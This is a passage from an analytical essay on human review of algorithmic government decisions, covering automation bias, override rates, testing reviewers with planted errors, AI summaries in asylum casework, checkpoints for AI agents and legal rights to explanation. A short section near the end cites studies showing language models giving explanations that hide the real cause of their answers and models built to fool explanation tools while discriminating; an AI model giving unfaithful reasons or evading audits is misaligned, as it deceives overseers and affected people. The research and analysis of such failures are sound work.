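Green examines the usual elements of "meaningful" oversight. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the model, but he cites evidence that they tend to use that power badly. Explanations of a model's output do not reliably help people use it, and can increase their trust in it when it is wrong. Neither training nor instructions to consider all the evidence eliminates automation bias. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green says that if a tool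 needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about COMPAS risk scores but allowed courts to consider them at sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Green thinks this condition did not resolve the court's concerns in practice. He wants agencies to prove first that their oversight works, not to hand decisions to software instead.

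Critics can reply that the evidence has improved. Many of the experiments Green relied on used members of the public and simulated cases, and he acknowledged that Allegheny's workers caught many of the tool's errors. The Colorado trial suggests that officials with a score can do better than officials without one. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though they could not test this directly because the law did not allow the software to decide.

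This reply is only a partial answer, because the Colorado teams had conditions that an oversight law does not guarantee. Five people discussed each case, they had information the model lacked, and they did not have to follow the score. Tomas, with ten minutes and a template letter, would equally satisfy a rule that an official must be able to override the software. The trial supports Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement more than it supports a general faith in human review.

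The Colorado tool counts against Green's view that an agency should change or abandon an algorithm that leaves out something essential to the decision. Its model leaves out the allegation, the most important fact in the case, because the details of new reports never reach the state computers that calculate the scores. Under Green's rule, the county would have had to drop the tool or change it, which it could not easily have done. Yet the tool was designed to let workers depart from the score, and it appears to have prevented injuries because they treated the score as a summary of the past and considered the allegation themselves.

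Human review also has benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. An official who telephones Rosa can ask for her payslips, hear that her rent is due on Friday and tell her what happens next. She is entitled to a fair hearing even if the official is no better than the model at ranking claims. Green accepts that discretion has this kind of value but doubts that people can use it reliably after seeing an algorithm's advice. The experiment with the wrong estimates of guilt gives some support to his doubt.

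The claim that oversight rules help agencies justify bad tools is harder to test than the claim that oversight fails. Agencies do cite human review to defend their tools, as Australia's disability agency did for its planned assessments and Medicare did for its AI reviews. These examples show that officials find the argument useful, but not that the agencies would have dropped the tools without it. Governments have also adopted many weak systems without promising anyone a meaningful review.

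### When the software gives its reasons in prose

The studies above tested numbers, grades and simple labels. Some of their evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. The 2026 admissions paper uses decisions from 2021 and 2022, and the Colorado trial ended eight months before ChatGPT's release. The European Commission researchers ran their experiment in 2023, but their models' explanations were plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. Officials now also read fluent AI-written case summaries and recommendations, and people may find a written argument harder to resist than a numerical score.

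*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The sources made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. When doctors judged that at least one source supported the model's answer, their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Some of this effect may arise because doctors who already found an answer convincing were more likely to judge that a source supported it.

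Whether such persuasion helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time alone, and the software makes its mistakes independently of the reviewer's. If the advice is right 90% of the time, then at the doctors' rates, supporting sources would lead the reviewer to correct about 208 of every 1,000 answers and change about 46 from right to wrong. If the advice is right 50% of the time, the reviewer would correct about 116 and change about 228 from right to wrong. The corrections and new errors balance when the advice is right about two-thirds of the time.

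Fraud flags are often far less accurate than that. If only 21% of an agency's flags were correct and a language model wrote a persuasive case for every flag, about four in five of those cases would argue for the wrong conclusion. Benefit officers might be better or worse than the doctors at resisting such arguments.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares how well people label items with different kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgement together with its reasoning and evidence did significantly worse than people without help. Their odds of a correct label fell by more than half, which would take someone who is right 70% of the time down to about 52%. People who saw only the judgement also did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

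The participants in these two studies were doctors and people labelling data, so the size of the effect on government officials is uncertain. The effect is a problem for regulators. In its draft guidance, the British regulator expects reviewers to understand a system's logic, and the cheapest way for an agency to meet that condition is to have the software write out its reasons. An official who reads those reasons may understand the recommendation better but be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

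## Setting up review that can change the outcome, and checking that it does

An official can correct a wrong recommendation only if the agency has given them the facts, enough time and the authority to act. Agencies usually decide these things before the first case arrives, sometimes without realizing it.

### Arranging the work

An agency has to decide which cases a person will review. Reviewing all of them gives every affected person a human check, and under the British regulator's draft guidance, any decision left unreviewed counts as automated. But if Rosa's agency has 1,000 staff hours for 10,000 recommended refusals, officials can spend only six minutes on each file. If they review only 2,000, they can spend half an hour on each. Managers may then choose the cases closest to the threshold, where the software is least certain, but this misses mistakes the software makes with high confidence,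 such as matching a claimant with a wealthier person of the same name. Choosing some of the 2,000 at random helps catch these mistakes, though officials will spend time on many routine files. If the law requires a person to review every case and the agency lacks the staff, it should have the software recommend fewer refusals.

The agency also controls what the official sees and when. The experiment with invented criminal cases supports letting officials form their own judgement first, and Green suggests testing a system that asks them for a preliminary decision. This takes longer and gives up some of the benefit when the software is right. As a compromise, the agency can show the facts behind a recommendation without the score. Tomas can check a note that the payroll record shows no income in March, but he cannot check a score of 0.74. Britain's welfare department goes further and hides the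 score on Universal Credit advances, so caseworkers cannot defer to it, but they also lose any information the model could have given them.

Managers with a backlog have good reason to want to cut the time per case, because people waiting for a decision cannot get on with their lives. Britain's Home Office reduced its queue of undecided asylum claims by 40%, from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025. But the UK's independent immigration inspector concluded in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that the speed had lowered the quality of decisions. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. More than 80% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey said they had too little time for an asylum interview. Cases also vary too much for an average time allowance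 to work well. A simple housing claim may need four minutes, while Rosa's needs a telephone call to a bakery.

Even with enough time, officials need the power to change the result. Australia removed that power in aged care for consistency, while Kentucky's judges kept it and used it in a way that widened a racial gap. An agency can let officials override a result if they give a written reason, and publish how often each office does so and in whose favour. The power should extend to the consequences of a flag, so that Tomas can restart Rosa's payments while he is still asking about her income. He also needs a way to report faults that will recur, such as late payroll files.

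If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a tired official will probably agree. The extra work does leave a record and discourage careless or prejudiced overrides. Allegheny County's call workers also corrected many of their tool's mistakes even though they needed approval to override it. The agency could ask officials to give a reason when they agree, too. But in an office that upholds 9,520 refusals, spending two minutes on each reason would take 317 hours, and officials would soon paste in a stock sentence. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of agreements would take less time and might get better answers.

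Officials also notice what happens to colleagues who disagree with the software. Agreeing with it can lead to discipline too. In a case Green describes, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. An agency cannot promise immunity to officials who override the software, because some overrides are motivated by favouritism or prejudice. But it can check overrides and agreements at the same rate and judge both by the recorded reasons, so that disagreement does not attract extra attention.

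Someone then has to check the reviewers. Senior colleagues know the work but answer to the same targets, while outsiders are more independent but take longer to learn the job. The Home Office relies mainly on colleagues, with technical specialists scoring decisions and senior caseworkers checking the specialists. Tuckett found that several units had skipped the senior checks, and that only 38% of the checks senior caseworkers made on decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Inspectors calculated that 54% of asylum decisions met the department's quality standard that year, while the department calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

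### Two offices with the same override rate

Agencies and regulators often judge human review by the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. Green points out that European and British guidance warned that decisions might count as automated if officials agreed with the software too often. Suppose Rosa's agency has offices at Hill Street and the Harbour. At each office, the software recommends 10,000 refusals and officials override 480.

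| | Hill Street | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals that were wrong | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals that officials overturned | 300 | 300 |
| Sound refusals that officials overturned | 180 | 180 |
| **All overrides** | **480** | **480** |
| Wrong refusals that officials let through | 700 | 0 |
| **Errors left after review** | **880** | **180** |

The override rate is 4.8% in both offices. Examining the overrides does not distinguish the offices either, because in each one 300 of the 480 corrected a real mistake and review led to a net 120 fewer errors. The offices differ only in the 9,520 refusals that officials left alone, of which 700 were wrong at Hill Street and none at the Harbour.

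A target override rate would make matters worse. If the agency told both offices to override 10% of recommendations, the Harbour's officials could comply only by overturning more refusals that were sound. The homelessness model by Pokharel and colleagues gives another reason to distrust the rate. When overrides are scarce, the best rate depends on how unevenly the benefits are spread across cases, not on their average size. If every override did twice as much good, a sensible caseworker would make the same number.

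Clerks in Poland's job centres could reject their software's result but rarely did. From 2014 the software gave each unemployed person points for 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work, and then assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and about a third of people were assigned the profile for which local offices had little to offer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks rejected the result in just under 1 case in 100. They mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared their supervisors' reaction if someone later questioned a decision.

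Staff rarely overrode the profiles, but they did not think the profiles were nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who adjusted a profile by choosing different answers in the interview would not have been recorded as overriding it. Another study of the Polish system, *How Context Matters*, traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as well as to the limits of human attention. Poland's Constitutional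 Court ruled against the legal basis for profiling in 2018, and the government decided to abolish the system.

### Tests that tell the offices apart

The most direct test is to reopen a random sample of finished cases. If an experienced official re-examines 500 of the 9,520 upheld refusals in each office, the Hill Street sample should contain about 37 mistakes and the Harbour sample none. At 40 minutes a file, each sample would take one person about nine weeks. Sampling only overrides would show the same share of mistakes in both offices, so the agency has to look mainly at cases where the official agreed with the system.

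The Home Office tried something similar in August and September 2025. Its Chief Casework Team re-examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 of them, or 79%, lacked enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett treats this as a limited exercise. Some of those applicants may well have been refugees whose interviews didn't gather enough evidence to prove it. Re-examination can also establish less in asylum cases. An official checking a housing claim can ask the employer what Rosa earned, but in an asylum case often nobody can establish what happened, so the re-examiner can judge only whether the reasoning was sound.

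The agency can test review more quickly by adding files with known mistakes to the ordinary queue and counting how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the agency planted 100 wrong refusals, Hill Street would catch about 30 and the Harbour would catch all of them. The agency should plant sound refusals too, because otherwise an official who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

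The files with planted errors have to look real, and old cases in which a tribunal reversed a refusal, with the names changed, are a good source. They also have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are involved, and managers should use the results to judge the review arrangements before they judge individuals. Planted errors can test only for mistakes somebody has thought of, so Tomas might spot every impossible date of birth and still never suspect a payroll file.

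Blind second decisions, in which another official decides the same case from the file without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision, can catch unexpected mistakes. Of 400 recommended refusals at Hill Street, a careful official working this way would approve about 40, while officials who saw the recommendation overrode about 19. That gap suggests that seeing the recommendation makes officials more likely to refuse. Two officials will also disagree for ordinary reasons, especially where the law leaves them discretion, so the agency needs some cases in which both work blind to learn how much disagreement is normal. If both rely on the same faulty payroll record, they will agree and both be wrong.

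### When the official reads a summary instead of the file

The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The tool makes no recommendation, so officials have nothing to override. If the summary leaves out a period in detention that the applicant described, an official who relies on it will decide the case without knowing about it.

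The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases handled with an AI summary and 95 without, in two units during 2024. Officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A sample of decisions scored about equally well in both groups. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions.

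However, technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Because officials never saw those summaries, the pilot could not show whether they would notice a bad one. Participants logged their own times, and the quality scores came from the assurance system described above, in a period when the senior checks went even worse than in the following year. Interviews are also a poor way to detect influence because people often do not realise an algorithm has changed how they decide, according to evidence Green cites.

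The designers left references to transcript pages out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some users complained. With references, an official could check a statement by opening one page instead of searching 50. References can also make people more trusting, as they did with the doctors who were shown a model's sources, so the benefit depends on officials opening the page.

The tool went into general use in April 2026. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the tool saves time mainly by helping them return to a case they already know, as some pilot users described. Otherwise, it saves time because they read less. Timings alone cannot show which is happening. The difference matters legally because an asylum decision-maker must look at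 all the material facts, as Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion* notes.

Nobody now reads every summary before officials use it. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for the Home Office to suspend the tool, drew on ministers' letters and freedom of information replies for *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The paper reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the result as 45 failures among 203 summaries, or 22%. If the specialists chose those summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The marking form is not public, so a failure may mean something different from the faults that led to 9% of summaries being removed in the pilot, and a faulty summary need not lead to a wrong decision.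 Still, about one official in five may be starting from a defective summary, and the main safeguard is that official's own reading of the transcript.

The Home Office could test this safeguard cheaply by giving officials closed cases with one material fact removed from each summary, and counting how many officials notice. According to Open Rights Group, the tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, which would help applicants, but officials who almost never find a mistake may stop looking for them.

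### When software acts before anyone looks

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by using other programs. In Rosa's agency, an agent could fetch payroll records, match them to claimants, write to employers, recalculate allowances and draft letters. If a file took 40 steps and the agent had a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, about 67% of files would have no mistakes. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, but if the agent picked the wrong employer at the third step, all the later steps would be consistent with that choice and therefore wrong.

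Officials cannot approve every step an AI agent takes. With 2,000 files a month and 40 steps per file, they would face 80,000 approvals, which at 30 seconds each would take 667 hours. Reviewing each file once for ten minutes, just before any payment stops, would take half as long. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that someone who approves every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting checkpoints according to how risky and how reversible an action is. An agent could fetch a record without approval, but not stop an allowance, because a missed payment can lead to an eviction that repaying the money later would not undo.

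A checkpoint at the end can miss an agent's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch them by reviewing the output alone. Tomas would not know from a finished letter that the agent had found two bakeries with similar names and chosen one. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents constantly make small discretionary choices like this about what to include and how to present it. The file that reaches Tomas should therefore list the records the agent opened, the alternatives it rejected and the steps that failed.

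An early checkpoint also helps where one mistake would affect later steps, as in matching a person to an employer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that software should pause only the work that depends on the result of the check. The agent could keep collecting rent statements while Tomas checks the employer, but it could not calculate the allowance until he finishes.

With AI agents, the main human decision may be setting limits on what the agents can do. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that what an executive approves may become a policy for a whole class of actions. If the head of Rosa's agency decides that agents can request documents but never stop a payment, that one decision will affect more families than a year of Tomas's reviews.

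The Singapore document would let agencies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, provided that the evidence of reliability comes from re-examined cases or planted errors, not from the approvals themselves. If officials miss mistakes, the agent's record looks clean, and the agency may remove their review when it is still needed. Published tests of agents cannot yet replace these checks. Rystrøm and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that combined realistic public-sector processes with measures of cost and fairness.

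### Proof first, then permission

Green would make an agency do much of this testing before it adopts a tool. The agency would first write a report on whether the software belongs in the decision. Green would forbid some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they become. For other uses, the choice depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the software has performed in rigorous, open tests. If a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software may handle most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide, using software only as far as research shows that it improves their decisions.

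The report must also show that the proposed human review works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the reviews, followed by monitoring after launch. Before launch, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a public meeting and then the council's approval before city departments use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the American procedure of publishing a draft rule and answering the public's comments.

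None of the 41 policies that Green reviewed required an agency to test officials and software together before use. Such a requirement would have changed the asylum pilot, because the Home Office would have had to keep some faulty summaries in the test. Robodebt would also have been hard to launch if the government had been required to explain income averaging in a public report.

The procedure takes a lot of staff time. Suppose officials working alone get 12% of cases wrong and the agency hopes software will reduce this to 10%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 3,800 decisions from officials with the software and as many from officials without it. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 1,300 hours, or about eight months' work for one person, and experts must already have settled the right answer in every test case. A national welfare agency can manage this, but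 a small town probably cannot. Sharing results between towns may not work, because Green himself cites evidence that officials' responses depend on local details. If a supplier replaced its model every few months, the agency would also have to decide when to test again.

Requiring approval has drawbacks too. Benefit claimants are a minority, and a council under pressure to save money might approve a harsh system even after reading the whole report. Delay also lets existing mistakes continue, including those that people make without software, and nobody asks an agency to prove that its existing staff decide well. Green answers, correctly, that an agency that rejects a tool can still make other changes, but people still have to wait for better decisions.

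Green wants evidence before a tool enters practice, but some of the strongest evidence about officials and software came from the Colorado trial, which used real cases. Laboratory tests could not have counted hospital admissions. An agency could ask for approval twice, first for a limited randomised trial and then, with the results, for general use. The families in the trial would bear a risk that nobody had yet measured, so an elected body should decide on the first request as well as the second.

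## Telling the person: notice, reasons and the chance to object

Reviewers inside an agency can miss a fact that the affected person could supply in one telephone call. Rosa Lind knows that her bakery files its payroll late, but her case file does not show it. To correct the mistake, she has to know that software flagged her claim, why it was flagged, and whom to tell.

An agency can give notice, reasons or a chance to object without giving the other two. A letter saying "we use AI to check claims" tells Rosa about the software but gives no reason for the decision. A letter saying that her income was too high gives a reason, but she can do little with it without a telephone number or a deadline. If she gets an appeal form but no reason, she doesn't know what to argue against. The three duties also come from different laws.

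### A hearing before the money stops

New York City could once end welfare payments without warning. After recipients sued, the city introduced a new procedure. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. The city then sent a letter giving its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask for a review by a more senior official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

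In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A person on welfare has no savings, so a wrongful decision may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Constitution therefore requires a hearing before payments end. The recipient must receive timely notice with detailed reasons and be able to speak to the decision-maker, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must state the reasons and the evidence, and must not have taken part in the decision under review. Under that rule, Tomas could not hear Rosa's appeal of his own decision.

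The Court found no fault with the content of the city's notices and thought that a letter combined with a personal talk with a caseworker was probably the most effective way to inform people. An agency that automates the letter and removes the caseworker gives people only the letter.

Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that many of them could never pay the money back. The majority accepted this but replied that agencies could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. Suppose a benefit pays 500 crowns a month, 100 people contest a decision to end it, and 60 of them turn out to be ineligible. If hearings take two months, the agency pays those 60 people 60,000 crowns that it may never recover, compared with 30,000 if hearings take one month.

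The Court later limited the rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need. But in 1988 Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act to protect people identified by a computer match. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, the Act forbids agencies from cutting anyone off because of a match until they have verified it and let the person respond. HMRC's travel-data scheme, which suspended payments first, would have broken such a rule. The article argues that American agencies now follow these protections in form but not in substance, for example by sending notices whose "reason" is a code that nobody can contest.

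### What Europe's data protection law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. The EU's highest court interpreted this right in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. Another Austrian court, responsible for enforcing that ruling, asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert's list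 included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

According to the Court of Justice's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria cannot keep a law that normally allows such requests to be refused to protect trade secrets.

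A public agency that buys a score cannot refuse to explain it because the supplier's method is confidential. It should make sure its contract lets it obtain the explanation.

British agencies must still provide meaningful information. According to Shoosmiths, they usually have a month to answer a request, and people may also object to any use of their data for a public task, even if an official makes the decision. The agency must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. The right to object covers far more government software than the rules on automated decisions do, although a benefits agency will often be able to show such grounds.

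### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, an agency that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. The duty takes effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed high-risk duties. An agency can comply with one sentence and does not have to disclose the system's output.

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives a person the right to an explanation when an agency takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when an official is involved, so it covers decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

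The explanation required by Article 86 can contain little detail. The agency must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could say that the system produced a score, that an official considered the score together with the claimant's documents, and that the documents showed too much income. Nothing in the article expressly requires it to explain how the system produced the score. The right also excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, can be restricted by EU or national law, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR, but concludes that it can still be useful.

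Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties that the EU postponed, but it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether people can use it before December 2027. It gives no right to a new decision, so people have to rely on ordinary administrative law for that. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks the EU to encourage explanations that people do not have to request, and to give people a right to complain when they receive none.

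Colorado passed a comparable law, which guaranteed notice, explanation and human review in some sectors. The Contrarian reports that the state cut it back in 2026, within weeks of the US Justice Department joining a lawsuit against it.

### Two letters about one decision

Suppose that Ms Dahl, who is 79, receives 14 hours of home care a week. After a nurse's visit, the care agency's software puts her at a lower level. The agency could write:

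> Dear Ms Dahl,
>
> After your recent review, our system assessed you as level 3. Your services will change from 1 June.

This would probably satisfy Article 26, because it mentions a system. Ms Dahl cannot tell whether level 3 is better or worse than what she had, what the system knew about her, or whether anyone can change the result. The agency could write this instead:

> Dear Ms Dahl, we plan to reduce your home care from level 4 (14 hours a week) to level 3 (9 hours a week) on 1 June. A computer program worked out your level using only the answers that Hanna Weil, a nurse, recorded when she visited you on 14 April. She recorded that you need help with dressing (3 points), getting out of bed (4) and preparing meals (4), and that you have had falls in the past year (2), which makes 13 points. Level 3 is 10 to 15 points and level 4 is 16 to 21. You had 16 points last year, and the only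 difference is that last year's nurse recorded that you need help with washing on some days (3 points), while this year's answer was that you wash without help. If you do need help on some days, you should stay at level 4. Peter Amsel, a care officer who has the power to change your level, compared the answers with your doctor's letter but has not spoken to you. If you disagree, you can telephone 555 0142, write or visit our office by 20 May, or a relative, carer or doctor can do this for you. You do not need to send documents. An officer who had no part in this decision will look at your case again. You will keep your 14 hours until that officer decides, and you will not have to pay for them if the answer is still level 3.

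Ms Dahl, or a daughter who knows her mother has stopped using the shower, can see at once what to dispute. The letter also states what the human reviewer did not do, information that agencies tend to leave out. Software can fill in nearly all of the text from the record of the calculation, so the extra cost per letter is small.

A care manager might worry that the letter tells people which answer to give. Some people will exaggerate, but the agency can send a nurse to check. The argument for secrecy is stronger for software that looks for fraud than for software that measures how much help someone needs.

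### When a model has no short reason

The second letter is easy to write because the program adds up a few points. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, is also easy to explain because the letter can list the questions and answers that led to the result.

Explaining how much each fact added to a score is harder when the facts interact. Suppose a model adds 4 points only if someone both lives alone and has had falls. Removing either fact takes away all 4 points, so a letter that listed each fact's full effect would account for 8 points when the model added 4. Splitting the points equally makes the total right but misleads the reader, because someone who proves that she never fell will lose 4 points, not the 2 listed in the letter. Models that combine hundreds of variables, such as neural networks, contain very many such interactions.

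Agencies can avoid some of this by explaining what would have changed the result instead of giving each fact a share of it. But there may be too many possible changes to list, since 15 facts about a person make 105 pairs that might change the result together. The agency should choose facts that the person can dispute or prove, since telling Ms Dahl that she would get more care if she were 90 doesn't help her.

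Some true reasons are also useless to the person. A model may score people partly on how often they have moved house, which they cannot dispute if the record is correct. Rosa's agency would have to admit that it flagged her partly because of how many reviews its staff could do that month. An agency that is embarrassed to put a reason in a letter should ask whether it ought to use that reason.

An agency with a model like this should first build a simple one on the same data and compare them. If the complicated model finds 10,500 errors in benefit claims and a points table finds 10,000, the agency has to decide whether the other 500 are worth more than being able to explain every result. If it keeps the complicated model, it can limit the model to choosing which files an official reads. The official then decides from the payslips, without seeing the score, and gives reasons based on the payslips.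 The letter to the claimant should still say that software selected the claim. If neither approach works, the agency should not let the model decide what anyone is entitled to.

### South Africa's appeal without evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had an appeal process, but its rules excluded evidence that could have made appeals useful. Buhle Sibya received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023. According to Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026), she learned that a check with her bank had found additional income, which was 1,000 rand towards her mother's burial.

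So Sibya had a reason for the refusal, and she knew exactly what was wrong with it. But the regulations barred people who appealed from submitting evidence they had not given when they applied, and the online form accepted only the information it asked for. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* reports that the appeals tribunal examines the agency's records, the bank checks and the income databases, the same kinds of source that lead to refusals. Each refused month also needs its own appeal, which can take 60 to 90 days. Someone refused every month for a year would have to file 12 appeals to recover 4,440 rand.

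In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala struck down the ban on new evidence, the bank check, the check against government databases and the rule that people could apply only online. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including money held for someone else. Twala ruled that income means regular money from work, business or investments, and found that the government had used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

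The National Treasury replied that no other method could test the means of so many people as reliably, and that a wider appeal could correct the mistakes. Twala agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against abuse, but thought that people this poor could not wait for an appeal. The Treasury's point is some reason not to ban the bank check altogether. The agency could keep the check and, before refusing anyone, ask what an unexpected deposit was for, a question Sibya could have answered in one sentence. As a fallback, the campaigners had proposed that the court suspend the check only until the agency had fixed its faults.

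Some of the refusals had causes other than software. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations made the results of bank checks decisive and also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand. The government later raised the limit to 624 rand to settle another case.

The ruling has not taken effect, because the government's appeal suspends it. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury warned that complying could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and that the judges questioned an online-only process for applicants too poor to own a phone. In late November the court had still not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

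Arkansas also lost in court, over an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care hours, which nurses had previously set using their judgement. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. That reasoning protects people against new rules introduced without proper public notice, but it does not establish what a letter to one disabled person must say.

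### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation written after the result may be plausible but false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can deliberately build a model that discriminates while two popular explanation tools attribute its results to harmless factors.

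Explanations in prose have a similar weakness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Newer models may behave differently, but an agency should not assume that a fluent explanation gives the real reason for an output.

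The woman in the Austrian case had reason for the same suspicion. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), yet she failed the credit check. The court's expert wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other results.

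An agency can check whether the reasons in its decision letters are true. For a sample of 200 letters, it changes the one fact in each person's file that the letter says would have altered the result, then runs the same version of the model again. If the result changes in only 190 cases, the other ten people received a false reason. The agency can do this only if it has stored the data and the model version behind each decision.

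Officials also invent reasons afterwards, and nobody can rerun an official's decision to check them. English courts deal with this by holding agencies to the reasons they wrote at the time. In a 1996 homelessness case, *Ermakov*, the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend its decision with a different reason from the one in its letter. Courts could apply the same rule to decisions made with software. If the letter to Ms Dahl gave her washing as the reason, the agency could not later defend the decision by citing her age.

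### People who never appeal

The Supreme Court in *Goldberg* quoted a warning that pursuing an appeal takes security, awareness, tenacity and an ability "which few dependent people have". Fewer than 1 in 100 older Australians asked for a review of their care assessment. In South Africa, campaigners estimate that online-only access to the SRD grant shuts out about 14% of eligible people (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). Appeals are online too.

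Even people who persist may get no answer in time. The Contrarian describes Robert Austin, a father in Texas who was living in his car with his daughter in 2022 after the state's software wrongly denied them food stamps and Medicaid. He called repeatedly but never reached anyone who could explain the denial. In Indiana, Omega Young lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital with cancer, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

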